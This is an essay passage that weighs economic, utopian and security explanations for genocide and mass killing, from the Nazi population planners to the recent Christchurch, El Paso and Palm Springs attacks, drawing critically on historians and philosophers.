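Historians disagree about whether such plans explain the murder of the Jews, though few deny that the plans existed. In November 1941, Hinrich Lohse, the Reich Commissar in the Baltic states, asked his superiors whether to kill Jews regardless of age, sex and usefulness to the economy. They answered that economic considerations were "fundamentally irrelevant" (Noakes, 2004). This is strong evidence against an economic motive, because Lohse had asked about the point on which Aly and Heim and their critics disagree.

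The killing also extended far beyond the overpopulated Polish countryside. In the middle of a war, the Germans used trains and men to bring Jews to the camps from all over Europe. *The Origins of the Final Solution*, a review in the London Review of Books, adds that in January 1945, when Soviet guns could already be heard, the SS marched the remaining prisoners out of Auschwitz instead of abandoning them. Heim accepted in her interview that economics can't explain why Germans searched the remotest Greek island for Jews, and that she and Aly may have overemphasised economics. She still thought the mixture of antisemitism and economic planning had made the genocide possible.

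Christopher Browning made a different objection in *The Path to Genocide* (1992). He divided the Germans who ran the ghettos into those who wanted the inhabitants to die off and those who wanted to put them to work. The second group mostly got its way in Łódź and Warsaw, until the workshops and their workers were destroyed on orders from above. If he is right, economic reasoning often favoured keeping Jews alive. In a later article, *Hitler, Antisemitism, and the Final Solution* (2023), he argues that antisemitism and a belief in history as a struggle between races were central to Hitler's outlook.

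Housden (1995), in *Population, Economics and Genocide*, reports Dan Diner's criticism that Aly and Heim took the planners' bureaucratic language at face value and mistook rationalisations for motives. Diner also thought that Nazi economics had redefined the person, since someone's value as a worker now depended on race. The example with two standards of living illustrates his point, because the formula doesn't determine who should get 4 units and who should get 1. The planner must have decided that before calculating. Aly replied that planners had linked the "Jewish question" with population from 1938 onwards, and that they saw the murder of the Jews and the reduction of the Slavs as two stages of one programme.

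Housden tests this reply against the 38 volumes of Hans Frank's official diary. Frank governed Poles and Jews in the same territory, under the same shortages, so comparing his treatment of the two groups shows how much the economic argument mattered.

| | Poles | Jews |
|---|---|---|
| Plans in early 1941 | Germans to replace them over 15 to 20 years | all to go within a foreseeably short time |
| Food shortage of December 1942 | officials discuss letting many starve, but don't adopt the plan | mass murder already well under way |
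| Need for labour in 1943 | Frank decides to raise workers' rations from September | SS and police destroy three labour camps in November |

The need for workers improved the Poles' chances of survival but not the Jews'. Housden agrees that a general scheme covered both peoples by March 1941, but he considers population economics marginal to the murder of the Jews. His evidence comes from one governor, though it fits well with the answer Lohse received.

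Reiss (1995), in *Gotz Aly and Susanne Heim. Vordenker der Vernichtung*, points out that the Nazis had made Jews "unproductive" by taking away their businesses, so their low productivity can't explain why the Nazis picked them out. He also finds no direct evidence that the experts' papers led to the political decisions, and suggests that some may have justified decisions already taken. Heim offered some evidence of influence. Frank's government discussed a report on the Warsaw ghetto at three meetings, and Himmler based a speech on a paper by his chief planner. This shows that the leaders used expert advice, but not that they would have spared the Jews without it.

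Heim's most revealing example is a paper on rebuilding Hamburg, written in October 1945 by an economist who had advised Frank's government. The city was overcrowded with refugees, and he described its problem much as he had described Poland's, as too many people and too little machinery. He noted that one option was to employ three-quarters of the population and let the rest die, but rejected it because there was no way to select who should die. In Poland the Nazis had already selected the victims by race, but the victims in Hamburg would have been Germans.

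Aly and Heim therefore seem largely right about the planned famine in the Soviet Union and wrong about the main cause of the Holocaust. Noakes fairly concedes that the experts helped to create a climate in which extermination could look like a solution. But no theory of population that counts everyone's well-being would have supported the experts' plans, because the plans gave no weight to the well-being of tens of millions of people. The experts also did not object to high birth rates among Germans.

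This arithmetic is common. Lianos also fixes the standard of living and solves for the number of people, dividing a ceiling on world output by $11,000 per person to get about three billion. He wants to reach that number through smaller families, and he applies the same standard of living to everyone.

### A future worth any price

Aly and Heim's blame extended beyond one group of economists. They endorsed the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's idea, in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), that modern states treat society as a garden. A gardener with a design sees some plants as weeds, however healthy they are, and pulls them up for the sake of the whole. Noakes finds the comparison useful as a warning but thinks it neglects the particular history of the Holocaust. Many modern states have had grand designs, and the comparison doesn't explain why Nazi Germany singled out Jews.

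Karl Popper had attacked such designs in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. He contrasted "utopian engineering", which starts from a blueprint of the ideal society and judges every act as a step towards it, with "piecemeal engineering", which tackles the worst present evils one at a time. He preferred the second, partly because people have no rational method for settling which ideal is best and so are likely to settle it by force. He also argued that a complete reconstruction hurts so many people that its planners learn to ignore complaints, including those that would have revealed their mistakes. It also takes so long that the next generation of leaders may want a different ideal, and then the first generation's sacrifices achieve nothing.

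Popper traced the blueprint back to Plato's *Republic*, where the philosophers founding the ideal city begin by wiping the canvas clean and send everyone over ten to the countryside. Aly later used a similar image, describing the wartime experts as thinking in terms of a *tabula rasa*, or blank slate. In a 1947 lecture, "Utopia and Violence", Popper argued that nobody should sacrifice one generation for the happiness of later ones.

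"The Pursuit of the Ideal" (Isaiah Berlin, 1988) explains why the ideal of a perfect society is so tempting. If all human problems had a final solution, any sacrifice to reach it would be justified, and anyone who stood in its way would be holding back everybody's happiness for ever. Berlin thought such a solution was impossible in principle. Liberty and equality, or justice and mercy, are all real goods, and more of one can mean less of another, so no society could have all of them in full. A planner who asks for deaths to bring about a perfect society is therefore asking for them in pursuit of an incoherent goal. Berlin allowed that desperate situations can call for sacrifices, but he objected to causing deaths that are certain now for a distant goal that may never be reached.

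Steven Pinker described the argument as a calculation in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). If everyone in a utopia would be happy for ever, its value is infinite, and a few million deaths seem minor by comparison. By the same reasoning, anyone who knows what the plan offers and still resists it must be infinitely wicked. Pinker also warned that real people seldom fit a utopia's simple plan, so the planner may decide to leave some of them out.

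The calculation also works with a finite value. In the earlier example of replacing everyone, a permanent gain of 1 per cent took 100 years to make up for the killing of eight billion people. Berlin's objection doesn't apply to this version, because a society can be 1 per cent happier without being perfect. Popper's objection still applies, because the planner has no good way of knowing that the improvement will come or last.

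Peter Singer raised a similar worry about his own allies in "The Hinge of History" (2021). Longtermists think that improving the very long-term future is a leading moral priority, and many of them care above all about preventing human extinction, because extinction would prevent all future lives. Singer agreed that extinction would be terrible, but he recalled that Soviet leaders excused their crimes by appealing to the communist society to come, and that Hitler promised a Reich of a thousand years. He didn't accuse any longtermist of favouring atrocities, but pointed out that Marx hadn't foreseen what others would do in his name. He advised preferring ways of reducing extinction risk that also help people alive now or soon.

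In their defence of longtermism, *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and William MacAskill had already argued that people ought to choose roughly the best option for the far future when the stakes are very high, but only if doing so breaks no serious moral constraint and demands no excessive sacrifice. MacAskill says in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that concern for the future doesn't justify violating people's rights, and that calculations in favour of harming people for a greater good are almost never right in practice.

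This is a good answer to anyone who thinks longtermism implies mass killing. It answers Singer less well, because he worried that people might misuse the idea, and a ruler can invoke the claim about stakes and ignore the claim about rights. But rulers can do that with nearly any important goal. If talk of the distant future is especially dangerous, it should have played an especially large part in actual mass killings.

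### What studies of mass killing have found

Benjamin Valentino's *Final Solutions* (2004) supports part of the utopian explanation. He defines a mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years, and compares eight cases, including the Soviet Union, China, Cambodia, Nazi Germany and Rwanda. He concludes that a small group of leaders usually starts a mass killing because they see it as a means to an important goal, and that deep hatred in the wider population is neither necessary nor sufficient. Leaders often turn to killing after other methods have failed or seemed too slow, as the Nazis did after trying forced emigration and planning deportation to Madagascar.

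The important goal for some communist regimes was a new kind of society. When they took land from millions of peasants, many resisted, and the leaders chose to crush the resistance rather than give up the plan. But Valentino also notes that most communist states never carried out killing on this scale. They shared much of the same vision, so the vision alone can't explain why some regimes did.

A regime can kill for a perfect society and still want a larger population. The Khmer Rouge tried to turn Cambodia into a purely agrarian society between 1975 and 1979, and about 1.5 to 2 million of its nearly 8 million people died from execution, hunger, overwork and disease. Their leader, Pol Pot, said in 1977 that he wanted the population to reach 15 or 20 million within ten years.

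*Dangerous Speech and Dangerous Ideology* (Jonathan Leader Maynard and Susan Benesch, 2016) lists six ways speakers justify such killing. Three describe the victims as less than human, guilty of crimes, or dangerous. The other three describe the violence as the only option, a sign of virtue, or worthwhile for the sake of future benefits. Popper and Pinker worried about the last kind. The paper is mainly a guide to spotting dangerous speech, so it doesn't measure how much each justification contributes to mass killing.

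Leader Maynard's book *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022) offers a partial answer. He compares Stalin's repression, the Allied bombing of cities in the Second World War, the Guatemalan civil war and the Rwandan genocide. Only Stalin's repression involved an obviously utopian project. In all four cases, he finds that those responsible relied heavily on familiar ideas about security, such as self-defence, military necessity and the punishment of traitors, and took them to extremes. Promises of a better future played a smaller part, even under Stalin.

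The Great Terror of 1937–38 illustrates this well because it had numerical targets. In July 1937, a secret police order gave each Soviet region a quota of people to shoot, totalling about 75,000. Regional officials asked for higher quotas, much as Indian states later raised their targets for sterilisations. The police shot about 387,000 people under this order. Officials described the victims as former kulaks, criminals and other "anti-Soviet elements" who might turn against the state, especially if war came, and the quotas had nothing to do with an optimum population.

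Evidence from Rwanda suggests that threats mattered to ordinary killers too. Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators for *The Order of Genocide* (2006). They mostly said they took part because they feared the advancing rebel army, or what other Hutu would do to them if they refused. Prisoners have reason to play down their own hatred, so their answers may not be entirely honest, but they could just as easily have used an imagined future society as an excuse.

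Four or eight cases are too few to show how often each justification matters in general, and what leaders say in public may differ from what they want. The two explanations are also more compatible than they seem. A peasant who wants to keep his farm threatens nobody until a government decides to abolish private farms. The plan for a new society makes him an enemy, and fear of such enemies then becomes the reason to kill. Popper and Berlin were right to distrust the plan, but guarding only against utopians would overlook the military governments and wartime democracies that have killed civilians on a huge scale in the name of security.

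Population pressure can contribute to killing without anyone mentioning it. Before the genocide, Catherine André and Jean-Philippe Platteau were studying a very crowded commune in north-western Rwanda where families fought bitterly over shrinking plots of land. They reported in 1998 that about 5 per cent of its inhabitants had died in the violence, although almost all the inhabitants were Hutu and so were not the genocide's intended victims. Many of the dead had owned more land than their neighbours or had been involved in disputes. Shortage of land seems to have been one cause of these deaths, even though the genocide's organisers spoke about Tutsi and rebels.

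### Three attackers and their stated reasons

In three recent attacks, the killers did mention overpopulation or the badness of life, but these reasons explain less than they seem to.

On 15 March 2019, an Australian man murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He believed that Muslim immigrants were replacing white Europeans, and he described his views as partly environmental. On 3 August 2019, a white nationalist murdered 23 people at a shop in El Paso, Texas, after publishing a text in which he praised the Christchurch attacker and claimed that a smaller population would use fewer resources. He pleaded guilty in a federal court in 2023 and admitted that he had chosen his victims because he believed they were Hispanic.

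Graham Macklin examines the environmental claims of both men in *The Extreme Right, Climate Change and Terrorism* (2022). Neither wanted every group's population to shrink. The Christchurch attacker complained about low birth rates among white people, which makes no sense if his concern was the size of the world's population. The El Paso attacker blamed his own country's consumption for environmental damage, then drove hundreds of miles to attack people of a particular origin. Both used overpopulation as an argument about who should live where, as the German planners had. The 74 deaths also had a negligible effect on the world's population, which grows by that many people in about half a minute.

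In the third case, a man set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. According to federal prosecutors, he was an antinatalist and a pro-mortalist, meaning he thought that people should not bring others into existence without their consent and that it is best not to exist. These beliefs are closer to negative utilitarianism than to any theory of an optimum population, and the target does fit them, because the clinic helped people to have children.

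Even so, the belief alone doesn't lead to the bombing. David Benatar, the best-known philosophical antinatalist, argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that starting a life always harms the person who lives it. But he distinguishes between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing, and thinks that people who already exist usually have an interest in staying alive. His argument gives people a reason not to have children, but no reason to injure those who do.

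The attackers' circumstances don't fully explain what they did either. The Royal Commission found that the Christchurch attacker had few close relationships, had held racist views from a young age and had spent years reading extremist material online. Lawyers for the El Paso attacker said he had a serious mental illness. According to news reports, a close friend of the Palm Springs bomber had died a few weeks before his attack. Many people are lonely, ill or bereaved, and many believe that the world is overpopulated or that life contains too much suffering, but almost none of them attack anyone.

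An attacker who publishes his reasons is also trying to recruit others and to make his crime look like the necessary result of his reasoning. Researchers can learn from the text which ideas he found useful, and from his choice of victims which of those ideas he took seriously. To find out whether an idea made him more likely to kill, they would have to compare him with people who held the same idea but did not attack anyone, and courts rarely hear about those people.
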